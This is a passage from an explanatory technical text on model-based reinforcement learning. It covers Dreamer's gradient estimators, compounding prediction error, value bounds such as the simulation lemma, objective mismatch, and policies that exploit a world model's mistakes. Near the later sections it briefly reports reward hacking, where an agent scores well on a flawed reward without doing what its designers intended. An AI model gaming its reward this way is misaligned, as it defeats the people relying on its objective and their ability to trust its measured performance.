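DreamerV3 updates its policy with a score-function gradient, best known in the form called Reinforce. This uses the imagined outcomes but does not require differentiating through the model that produced them. PILCO and the original Dreamer instead differentiate through the model, calculating how a small change in an action would change each later state and reward. Dreamer does this by backpropagating through the critic, the reward predictor and the transition function.

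The cart's third push shows the difference. As before, the predicted final position is 2.30 + 0.53a, and the score is minus the squared distance from 3. Let the policy draw its push from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Each draw gives an estimate of how the expected score changes with the mean:

| Push drawn | Gradient through the model | Score-function gradient |
|---|---|---|
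| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 1.4 | −0.04 | 0.40 |

Over many draws, both columns average 0.185. But the standard deviation is 0.11 for the first method and 0.32 for the second, the score-function method, which therefore needs about eight times as many draws for the same precision. The gap usually widens with more controls, because each action gets credit or blame for the effects of all the others.

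An agent that trains in a model can draw more samples. Micheli and colleagues use Reinforce in IRIS because imagined trajectories are plentiful. They also subtract the critic's value from the return, as in the table, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average.

The gradient through the model has high variance when small changes grow along the trajectory. Suppose a pole near its balance point tips 10% further at every step. A small change in the first push then has 4.2 times the effect after 15 steps and nearly 14,000 times the effect after 100. In some imagined trajectories the pole is still up at step 100, and the gradient is very large. In others it has already fallen, and the gradient is close to zero. The average of these gradients is unreliable unless the agent samples a very large number of trajectories. Abrupt contact forces cause a similar problem.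 Using short trajectories, with a critic to estimate the return after the last step, limits the growth.

The gradient through the model can also be missing or wrong. If the cart gets a reward of 1 for stopping within 0.1 of the target and 0 otherwise, the slope of the reward is zero almost everywhere, although sampled outcomes still show which pushes succeed. A button press has no slope at all, because the agent either presses the button or doesn't. For discrete choices like this, DreamerV2 uses "straight-through" gradients, which treat the choice as if it were its probability. These gradients have low variance but are biased.

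DreamerV2's loss can mix Reinforce gradients with gradients through the model. Hafner and colleagues found that Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari games, where actions are button presses, while gradients through the model worked substantially better on continuous control. DreamerV3 nevertheless uses Reinforce for every kind of action.

A score-function gradient is unbiased only with respect to the model's own rewards and transitions. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that zero-mean random errors in predicted rewards leave the Reinforce gradient correct on average and add noise that shrinks with more trajectories. More trajectories do not reduce systematic errors. If the reward predictor always gives the robot 0.5 too much for searching on low charge, a million imagined trajectories will still push the policy towards searching.

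### What recent systems use

Recent agents that train in imagination still commonly use score-function updates. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes the image decoder but keeps DreamerV3's actor and critic training unchanged, so that any gain must come from the new world model.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trains its policy using only the sign of each advantage. It raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, regardless of the size of the difference, so returns don't need rescaling between tasks. States with positive advantages and states with negative ones get equal total weight. If 90 imagined states have positive advantages and 10 have negative ones, each negative state counts nine times as much as each positive one. Another term penalises the policy for moving far from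 the behaviour it first learned by imitation. Dreamer 4 also starts only one imagined trajectory from each recorded sequence, which saves memory and makes each batch more varied.

Some methods for continuous control still use gradients through the model. *DiffDreamer* (2026) combines a Dreamer-style world model with a differentiable simulator, which supplies gradients as well as predictions, to fly a small four-rotor drone.

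## How do prediction errors turn into bad decisions?

A planner that searches in a model and a policy trained in one both rely on slightly wrong predictions. The harm depends on how the errors develop over a rollout and whether they change which action looks best.

Take the cart again. Its true rule for velocity is v' = 0.9v + 0.5a, and the agent's fitted rule is v' = 0.89v + 0.53a. If the agent pushes from rest with strength 1, the model predicts a velocity of 0.53 after one step, when the true velocity is 0.5. That error is only 0.03. But if the agent keeps pushing and the model continues from its own predictions, the error in position becomes much larger:

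| Steps | True position | Predicted position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.4 | 18.0 | +0.6 |
| 30 | 102.1 | 102.1 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 200.3 | 197.2 | −3.0 |
| 100 | 450.0 | 438.0 | −12.0 |

The model overestimates the push, so at first the predicted cart is ahead of the real one. It also overestimates friction, which gives the predicted cart a top speed of 0.53/0.11 = 4.82 instead of 5. From step 16 the predicted velocity is too low, so the predicted cart loses its lead and then falls behind, eventually by another 0.18 per step. The two errors in position cancel around step 30, so a test at that step alone would make the model look almost perfect. An agent that needs the cart at position 438 after 100 steps would choose this plan and overshoot by 12.

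### Errors that fade and errors that grow

The velocity error stops growing at 0.18 because friction removes a tenth of any difference in velocity at every step. Position errors do not shrink this way, because x' = x + v carries them forward in full.

Two simpler systems show how much this matters. Under the rule s' = 0.9s, two states that are 1 apart are 0.9 apart a step later. Under s' = 1.1s, they are 1.1 apart. Suppose a model of either system makes a fresh error of 0.01 at every step, always in the same direction. Its total error is then:

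| True rule | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s' = 0.9s | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| s' = s | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| s' = 1.1s | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

All three models are equally accurate over one step. Researchers call the growth of errors along a rollout compounding error.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a short proof of the general rule for deterministic systems. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. Each step adds at most ε and multiplies the old error by at most L, so

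error after k steps ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Here ε has to cover every state the rollout visits, including states with no data, so an error measured on the training records can be far too small. For the cart with the unnoticed drag, the one-step error at top speed was about a hundred times as large as in the recordings.

Friction usually makes L small. A pole that tips 10% further at every step has L = 1.1. A foot about to touch the floor can have a very large L, because the contact force starts abruptly.

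The agent's actions affect how quickly prediction errors grow. If the rule is s' = 1.1s + a and the policy always chooses a = −0.3s, the state and any error in it are multiplied by 0.8 at each step. If the agent instead follows a fixed plan of actions chosen in advance, errors are multiplied by 1.1 at each step. A model can therefore predict the results of a good feedback policy for much longer than those of a fixed plan.

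To measure how much errors compound, one can divide the model's error when it runs on its own predictions by its error when it is given the true state at every step. *SkyJEPA* (2026) used this ratio for a four-rotor drone. A model that predicted in a latent space accumulated error more slowly than one that predicted the drone's state directly.

### From wrong states to wrong values

An error of 12 in position matters only if it affects the reward. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's simulation lemma (2002) bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value.

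Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let h be the effective horizon, so no value exceeds h. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true and predicted next-state probabilities. This distance is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If the can-collecting robot's table gives its battery a 0.7 chance of surviving a search and the true chance is 0.6, the distance is 0.1.

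Run the same policy in the real environment and in the model, and let V and V̂ be its two value functions. If the model predicts rewards correctly, subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂) V(s') + γ Σ P̂ [V(s') − V̂(s')]

The sum with P − P̂ is the cost of misplaced probability. At most δ of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it can change the value by at most h, so this part is at most γδh. The sum with P̂ is an average of the value errors in the next states. If D is the largest value error in any state, this part is at most γD. Therefore

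D ≤ γδh + γD
D ≤ γδh/(1 − γ) = δh(h − 1)

If the model's rewards are also wrong by up to ε, the limit rises by εh. Transition errors matter more than reward errors at long horizons because the effect of transition errors grows roughly with the square of h, while that of reward errors grows in proportion to h.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this limit is too high and found the lowest one that is always true:

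error in value ≤ δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Original limit, δ = 0.01 | Tight limit, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original limit is ten times the largest value any policy could have. This is because the derivation above assumes that the model can misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states. At least 99% of the overlap remains after each step, so at least 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% is left after 100 steps, whereas subtracting 1% a hundred times would leave none.

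Their proof that the limit cannot be lowered uses an environment with two states, like a robot that earns 1 per step while it stands and nothing once it has fallen. In one version the robot never falls, and in the other it has a 1% chance of falling at every step and never gets up. With γ = 0.99, the standing state has a value of 100 in the safe version and about 50 in the risky one. So a model that overlooks a 1% risk of permanent failure can roughly double the estimated value of a policy.

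A wrong value leads to a wrong decision only if it changes the order of the options. With the robot's table of ten searches, constant searching looks worth 15.1 instead of 14.4, but recharging is worth 16.9, so the agent still chooses correctly. In general, the policy that looks best in the model can fall short of the best policy by at most twice the error in value. This limit is 1.65 when δ = 0.01 and h = 10. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight lemma to calculate how long a horizon is safe for a given δ.

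In practice nobody knows δ, because it refers to the worst state and action, and the agent may have no data there.

### Limits based on distance

The simulation lemma gives no useful bound for the cart. The model predicts a velocity of exactly 0.53 and the true velocity is exactly 0.5, so the two distributions don't overlap and δ = 1, the same value as for a prediction of 500. A useful bound for such systems has to use the distance between states.

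Timor and colleagues prove one that also separates errors in the dynamics from errors in the reward predictor. For deterministic dynamics,

error in return ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in reward and state. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π measure how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to small changes in their inputs. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.1, the formula multiplies reward errors by 10 and dynamics errors by 91.

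The result holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1, so discounting has to outweigh the growth of errors. Many systems fail this condition, including some that are easy to predict. For s' = 1.1s + a with the feedback policy a = −0.3s and γ = 0.9, the product is 0.9 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.29, although errors shrink at each step. The constant L_π measures how strongly the policy responds to the state, but not whether that response counteracts the drift, as it does here.

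Timor and colleagues tested the formula on 525 combinations of environment, policy and flawed model, made up of 150 synthetic systems and 375 standard control problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. The limit held every time, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual error in return (29 times on the control problems and 286 times on the synthetic systems). In the closest cases it exceeded the actual error by less than 0.1%, so dividing the limit by 65 would make it too low in those cases.

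According to such a formula, dynamics errors have less effect when the horizon is shorter, the model is smoother or the policy doesn't overreact to small changes in state, provided that smoothing the model doesn't make its one-step predictions much worse. A developer can't use the formula to calculate how much return a particular model will lose or how long its rollouts should be.

Worst-case constants can also give badly wrong numbers for finer decisions, such as how to split a fixed data budget between transition records and reward records. Timor and colleagues derived a formula for the best ratio. When they used worst-case constants in the formula on the control problems, the median answer was almost 2,000 times too high. When they instead measured how sensitive the value was to each error, the answer was within about 6% on their nonlinear test cases. But that measurement requires evaluating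 the policy in many slightly altered models, which may be impractical for large systems.

The same paper reports that, in a synthetic environment, ten times as many records cut the reward predictor's squared error to about a ninth of its original value, but cut the dynamics model's only to about four fifths.

### Why a better fit may not help

The formulas above depend on the model's worst error, while training reduces its average error over the records. Suppose the cart's track ends in a drop, and 1% of the records come from near the edge. Model A is wrong by 0.02 everywhere, so its average squared error is 0.0004. Model B is perfect except near the edge, where it is wrong by 0.15, so its average squared error is 0.000225. Model B has the lower loss, but an agent that uses it is more likely to drive off the track.

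*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. The model is fitted to maximize the probability it gives to recorded transitions, but the planner maximizes reward, and a better fit does not guarantee more reward.

In one study, researchers trained 1,000 models of the cart-pole task and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, and compared each model's likelihood on test data with the reward its planner earned. When the test data came from an expert's runs, planners using models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. When the data covered the whole range of states, there was no clear relationship.

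They also tracked cart-pole models during training. With data from the whole range of states, the reward peaked at a very different point in training from where the loss on held-out data was lowest. With a probabilistic model, the planner performed best when the model was only partly trained and then got worse, while the loss was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" took a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned movements were nearly the same as before except for a spike at one step. Ordinary training does not search for such weights, so this doesn't show that they are common, but it does show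 that a model's likelihood can't rule them out.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path, which helped the agent learn cart-pole from small data sets. But when the data lay too close to that path, the planner did worse, because the model hadn't learned what happens after a small deviation. The method also requires a good path in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

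Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, looked for the same problem in LeWorldModel, which predicts encodings instead of states. An error in an encoding has no natural unit, so they trained a small network to read positions and angles from the encodings of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted encodings. They then trained the world model for five more epochs (passes through the data) and tested it after each one.

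In the Push-T task, the first extra epoch reduced the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. By the fifth epoch, the error was 40% below its starting value, but success was only 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved after the first epoch in three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In Two-Room, further training cut the error by 93%, but success fell by 0.7 points.

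In the parts of the workspace where recordings were sparse, success started at 80%, reached 89% after one epoch and then stopped rising, so the task had not simply become too easy to show improvement. Each test used only 50 starting situations, though, so it couldn't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The success rate of an unchanged model varied by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds, which is more than many of the improvements researchers report from a single run. Prediction error therefore seems useful for telling a poor model from a decent one, but not for choosing among decent ones.

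*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between the predicted and true cost of any plan it considers, which makes that gap a better target for fitting the model than next-state error. Value-equivalent models follow a similar idea, since they are fitted to what the planner calculates instead of the next state. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys such models and other remedies.

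### Realistic videos, wrong outcomes

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that the same mismatch arises when researchers judge video models mainly by image quality. A model may show a cup rising with a robot's gripper when the gripper has actually missed it. Only a few pixels are wrong, but a policy that relies on this prediction will continue as if the robot were holding the cup.

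Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, tested several versions of the same robot policies in video models and in a simulator, from the same starting scenes. The standard models overestimated success, most of all for weak policies. One version of the policy π0 turned on a stove in 42% of simulator trials, but the team's initial world model put its success at 58%, and Ctrl-World, another video model, put it at 54%. These errors narrowed the gap between weak and strong policies, which makes the better one harder to pick out.

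Liu and colleagues attribute the prediction errors to demonstrations that mostly show success, and to a loss that gives the small region where the gripper touches the object no more weight than the background.

The initial model also underestimated a policy's weaknesses. When the researchers moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the training data, a fixed policy's success rate in the simulator fell by 68 points, but the model predicted a fall of 24.

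To correct the model, they trained it on recordings of a policy's own successes and failures, and on rollouts that continued from images it had generated. They also added a critic, a network that compares a whole generated rollout with the recorded result of the same actions. The critic's inputs are features from a separate network trained to predict video, which reflect how a scene changes more than how it looks. The corrected model predicted a 60-point fall for the moved bowl and a 50% success rate for the stove policy, which is closer but still too high. On four tasks with a real robot, policies trained in the corrected model had a success rate 12 points higher than those trained in the initial model.

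A model can also predict a policy's success rate correctly while getting its failures wrong. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce how, where and when policies fail. They ran five policies 50 times per task on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, both in the simulator and in each model. People then labelled the failures. The researchers also repeated the simulator runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

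| Correlation with the simulator across policies | Success rate | Stage at which the policy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator run again | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05, the best model on success rates | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator it failed to grasp the small block in 66% of runs and failed to place it in 16%. In DreamDojo the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would work on placing blocks, even though the policy's main weakness is grasping them.

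The researchers then compared 60 pairs of nearby scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply, for example because an object had moved a little. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model understated the change. Turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced one policy's success from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. The choice of scenes partly explains why understatement was so common, because a model has little room to overstate a change that is already large. Still, a second run of the simulator reproduced these changes to within about two points on average, while the models' average errors were 46 points or more. Each correlation in the benchmark uses only five policies per task, so the exact ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between them and the simulator.

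### Training for the rollout

An agent that uses model-predictive control limits how much errors compound by starting each new plan from the real state. Within a single rollout, researchers often combine three common remedies.

One way to reduce prediction errors is to train the model over several steps of its own predictions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found, using data from the ANYmal robot, that this can make long predictions much more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained on rollouts of two, four and eight chunks of 0.8 seconds each. They then measured how often the model ranked a successful sequence of actions above a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.823, 0.849 and 0.837, so eight chunks did no better than four.

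The choice of training target also mattered. The initial model scored 0.712. After training on its own rollouts with recorded outcomes as the target, but without the critic, it scored 0.791. Self Forcing, which also trains a model on its own rollouts but matches them to a teacher model's videos, scored between 0.685 and 0.702. It improved some measures of image quality but did not make the outcomes more accurate.

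Another remedy is to add noise to the past frames or states that the model receives in training. Otherwise, the model is trained only on perfect inputs, but in use it has to predict from its own slightly wrong outputs. *FeelWorld* (2026), a model of sight and touch for robots, combines this with multi-step training by adding Gaussian noise to each predicted latent state before using it as the next input. The noise level is close to the model's typical prediction error.

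Suppose a system's state is a single number that follows the rule s' = 0.9s, the recorded states have a standard deviation of 1, and training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the inputs. The best-fitting line then has a slope of 0.9/(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.83. The model shrinks errors in its input faster than the real system would, which keeps long rollouts stable, but it also pulls every prediction towards the average. With too much noise, the predictions would barely depend on the input.

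*Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, lists seven recent systems that train with noisy past frames. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) reports that such noise was essential for a driving simulator to withstand errors that build up frame by frame. The benefit of also adding noise when the model runs is less clear. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three ways of compressing the frames. With one of them, the generated video degraded severely when the past frames were clean, and adding a little noise prevented this. The noise made no difference with the other two.

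The simplest remedy is a shorter rollout, as in MBPO. But the shorter the rollout, the more the agent relies on its value function, which also has errors. With γ = 0.99, the value function's estimate has a weight of 95% after a rollout of 5 steps, 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that short rollouts can be worse than long ones. Their agent learned from a fixed set of recordings, without the usual penalty for unfamiliar actions. With short rollouts it badly overestimated its values and failed, but with rollouts of 64 to 512 steps it performed about as well as leading methods across 33 data sets. To limit the model's errors, they normalised the signals inside its networks and ended each rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold.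 This let rollouts run for hundreds of steps through well-recorded states but ended them early when they reached unfamiliar ones.

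## Why do policies exploit a model's mistakes, and what prevents it?

In *Take Cover*, a scenario based on the shooting game *Doom*, monsters throw fireballs across a room. The player's score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and fitted a model that predicts the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the model. In some of these simulated games, the controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could sometimes make it vanish by moving in a particular way. The player cannot do either of these things in the real game.

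Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the model because of the model's mistakes, but badly in reality. In "World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the controller could easily find ways to exploit these mistakes because its inputs included the model's internal memory, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model more random. The model assigns probabilities to several kinds of next image and draws one. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the model draw the likeliest kind less often. Suppose a monster has a 10% chance of firing at the next step when the temperature is 1. At 0.5 the chance falls to about 1%, at 0.1 it is less than one in a billion, and at 1.15 it rises to 13%.

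| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, and the best earlier result was 820. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller could not learn to dodge. At 1.15, the fireballs moved less predictably than real ones, so tricks that relied on the model's exact errors often failed. At 1.3, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less.

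The scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they don't show that 1.15 is the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could find that out only by testing the policies in the real game.

### Why a search finds the errors

If a model's errors are random, its estimate for one fixed plan is as likely to be too high as too low, but the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans are all really worth 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is typically about 13.2. The agent picks that plan, expects 13.2 and receives 10. With only ten plans, the highest estimate would be about 11.5, so searching more plans increases the overestimate.

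The agent loses no reward here because all the plans are equally good, but it does when the worse plans have larger errors. Suppose 990 familiar plans are worth 10, with estimates off by about 0.1, and ten unfamiliar plans are worth 5, with estimates off by about 5. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar plans averages 12.7, and about four times in five it is higher than every familiar plan's estimate. The agent then chooses an unfamiliar plan and receives 5 instead of 10, even though the model is accurate for 99% of the plans and unbiased for all of them.

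Training a policy is also a search, made of many small steps instead of one choice. Each update favours behaviour with high imagined returns, including behaviour whose returns the model overestimates. Such a mistake remains until the agent acts on it in the real environment and the model is refitted to the resulting data.

### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a case where policy A has a higher value than policy B under the model but a lower value under the true transition function. For example, when the can-collecting robot's model put the battery's chance of survival at 0.9 instead of 0.6, constant searching looked better than recharging but was worse.

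The paper proves that such a pair exists for almost every imperfect model if the environment has finitely many states and actions and the agent can make any small adjustment to at least one of its policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not eliminate such pairs.

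Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Raising p by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the policy's true value, and raising q by 0.01 adds 0.01. In the model these gains are swapped, 0.01 for p and 0.03 for q. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.02 then increases the true value by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 but reduces the value in the model by 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, so the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. Such reversals are ruled out only if the model's gains are proportional to the true gains at every policy, and then the model ranks all policies correctly.

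The definition follows an earlier one for reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed reward function without doing what its designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several of reward hacking. Reward hacking is easier to rule out in one respect. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, there is always a different reward function that never ranks two of them in the opposite order to the original, apart from some degenerate cases. No such guarantee holds for transition functions.

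An unavoidable reversal may still be harmless. The theorem puts no minimum on its size, and training may never produce either of the two policies. If the model prefers a policy worth 16.899 to one worth 16.900, nobody needs to worry. The paper therefore also defines a stricter kind of exploitation, in which the model prefers A by more than ε and reality prefers B by more than ε. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is at most

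H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

where δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, as in the simulation lemma. With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

- If δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 1 + 10 = 11 steps.
- If δ = 0.0001, it is 1 + 100 = 101 steps.

A model with a hundredth of the error is therefore safe over a horizon about nine times as long. DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 steps would require an error δ of about 0.000009.

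The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma. At δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the model's error in any policy's value is at most 1. If policy A's value were higher than B's by more than 1 in the model, but lower by more than 1 in the real environment, the errors in the two values would add up to more than 2, which is impossible.

A longer horizon would not be safe in general. Suppose the earlier robot, which earns 1 per step until it falls, chooses between a gait with which it never falls and one with the 1% risk of falling, and its model swaps the two. The wrong choice loses exactly 1 in reward at a horizon of 11 steps, but about 50 at a horizon of 100.

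The formula is hard to use in practice because nobody can measure δ. For the cart, δ is 1 however close the predictions are, so the safe horizon at ε = 1 is only two steps.

### A learned game with ten heroes

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) studies exploitation in a much larger game than *Take Cover*. Two teams of five heroes, radiant and dire, fight along three lanes lined with towers, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. The game has 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 ticks (time steps).

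Kieto's world model predicts the position, health and other properties of every unit. Hand-written rules handle a few things, such as when new units appear. The model's training data began with 2,000 recorded games between scripted bots, random players and PufferNet, a trained opponent that comes with the game. A policy learned inside this model to control one team against a copy of PufferNet. Its imagined episodes lasted 1,400 ticks, compared with about 15 steps for agents like DreamerV3. Real games were used to train the model and to choose the best version of the policy, but not to update the policy directly.

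At first, the policy could not train for long without collapsing. In two runs it reached about 30 wins in 60 real games as Radiant, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. Kieto reset the runs nine times in all, but the collapse kept recurring. One run's learning rate was six times the other's, yet both collapsed after about the same number of updates.

Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model revealed the collapse. During the slower run, real wins had a correlation of only 0.23 with imagined reward, 0.16 with imagined deaths, −0.10 with imagined towers taken and −0.37 with the randomness of the policy's choices. The problem was obvious in the real games, where kills and deaths fell together with wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82). The policy was learning to stop fighting because staying out of fights earned more reward in imagination, where the model gave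 heroes too much reward for safely gathering experience points and dying was penalised.

The model's errors on the policy's own games also favoured the policy. It predicted about the right number of tower falls on the kind of games it was first fitted to, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games, where only 29% of the predicted falls happened. After 200 ticks, its errors in hero and tower health were larger than if it had predicted no change.

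Kieto corrected the model by continually refitting it, drawing a quarter of each training batch from the policy's 100 most recent real games. The refitted model predicted 1.16 times as many tower falls as there were in the real games, and 52% of the falls it predicted happened. Its error in hero positions after 200 ticks fell from 22.8 to 9.7 map squares.

To measure the effect of refitting, Kieto froze the old and refitted models and trained policies in each from the same starting policy, with two runs per model. After 40 updates, the policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of 600 real games as radiant, and those trained in the refitted model won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

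### Anchoring the policy to real results

The other remedy was an anchor, which is a copy of the policy that has done best in real games. Training adds a penalty for moving away from it:

penalty = 0.3 × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from DreamerV3's loss, applied here to action probabilities. Suppose the anchor attacks 60% of the time in some situation. A new policy that attacks 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.006. One that attacks only 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.23. The policy can therefore make small improvements with almost no penalty, but the imagined gain has to be large before it switches to rarely attacking.

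A fixed anchor would eventually hold the policy back, so a new version that looks at least as good as the anchor plays 300 more real games on each side. It becomes the new anchor if it wins at least nine more games as Radiant. In a separate test from one starting policy, adding the anchor prevented the collapse, while removing the penalty for dying only delayed it by about ten updates. With both changes, the main run needed no resets and replaced its anchor four times in 69 updates.

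| Training set-up | Real games won as radiant |
|---|---|
| Short imagined episodes with the game's own reward | 0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More computers | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, and new rewards for intermediate goals | 33.7% |
| Continual refitting of the model | 53.0% |
| Anchor, and no penalty for dying | 70.2% |

The largest jump came from reducing the reward for what the model overrated. The final policy won 421 (70.2%) of 600 games that Kieto had not used for any decision. It won none of its games as dire. PufferNet doesn't win as dire against itself either, and it wins all of its games as radiant in less than half the time the policy takes, so the 70.2% win rate does not mean that the policy is the better player.

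### What the policy learned from a partly wrong game

Kieto also compared the refitted model with real games one mechanic at a time, counting an event as correctly predicted if the real one happened within four ticks. The last column shows the policy's behaviour in real games, with PufferNet's in brackets where Kieto reports it.

| Event | Predicted events that happened | Real events predicted | Predicted per real event | Behaviour in real games |
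|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 33% | 35% | 1.06 | 9.95 towers taken per game (6.2) |
| Hero deaths | 47% | 20% | 0.42 | 3.3 deaths per kill (0.8) |
| Stuns | 2% | 0% | 0.17 | Stun before 7% of kills (26%) |
| Heals | 3% | 3% | 0.91 | 0.13 allies reached per heal (0.83) |
| Ability casts | 24% | 48% | 2.02 | About the same rate as PufferNet |

Towers fall at about the right rate in the model, and the policy destroys more of them than PufferNet does. Heroes in the model survive fights that would kill them in the real game, and the policy sends them into too much danger. The policy wins by pressuring every lane at once, with little teamwork.

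Kieto concludes that a policy's skill at each game mechanic is limited by how accurately its world model predicts that mechanic. The observed pattern fits this conclusion, but no experiment has tested it, for example by improving only the model's predictions of stuns. There is also some evidence against it. The model predicts twice as many ability casts as actually happen, yet the policy casts at a normal rate. The policy also played in this style before the refitting began, so a better model made the style more successful without changing it.

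The study covers one game and one opponent, and each version of the main loop ran only once. The refitted model accounts for 9.2 points of the last stage's gain, and Kieto cannot separate the causes of the rest. The method used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy, so it did not save real experience.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Ha and Schmidhuber needed real games to choose a temperature, and Kieto needed them to refit the model and move the anchor. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings has no real games to check against. The usual remedy is pessimism, which treats the model's predicted outcomes as worse wherever the predictions are uncertain.

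Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built this into the reward. Their method trains a policy on short rollouts, like MBPO, but replaces each reward with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The robot's model overrates its battery, misplacing 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 of the probability when the robot searches on low charge. With u = 0.3 and λ = 1, each such search gets 0.3 less reward in the model. The value of constant searching falls from 17.6 to 16.1, while recharging stays at 16.9 because it never relies on the doubtful prediction. The agent now correctly chooses recharging.

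Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where u is never smaller than the true error. With rewards between 0 and 1, misplacing a share u of the probability can, as in the simulation lemma, raise the estimated value by at most γu/(1 − γ). If λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalty cancels the largest possible overestimate at every step. A policy's return in the penalised model is then never higher than its true return, and for any policy π,

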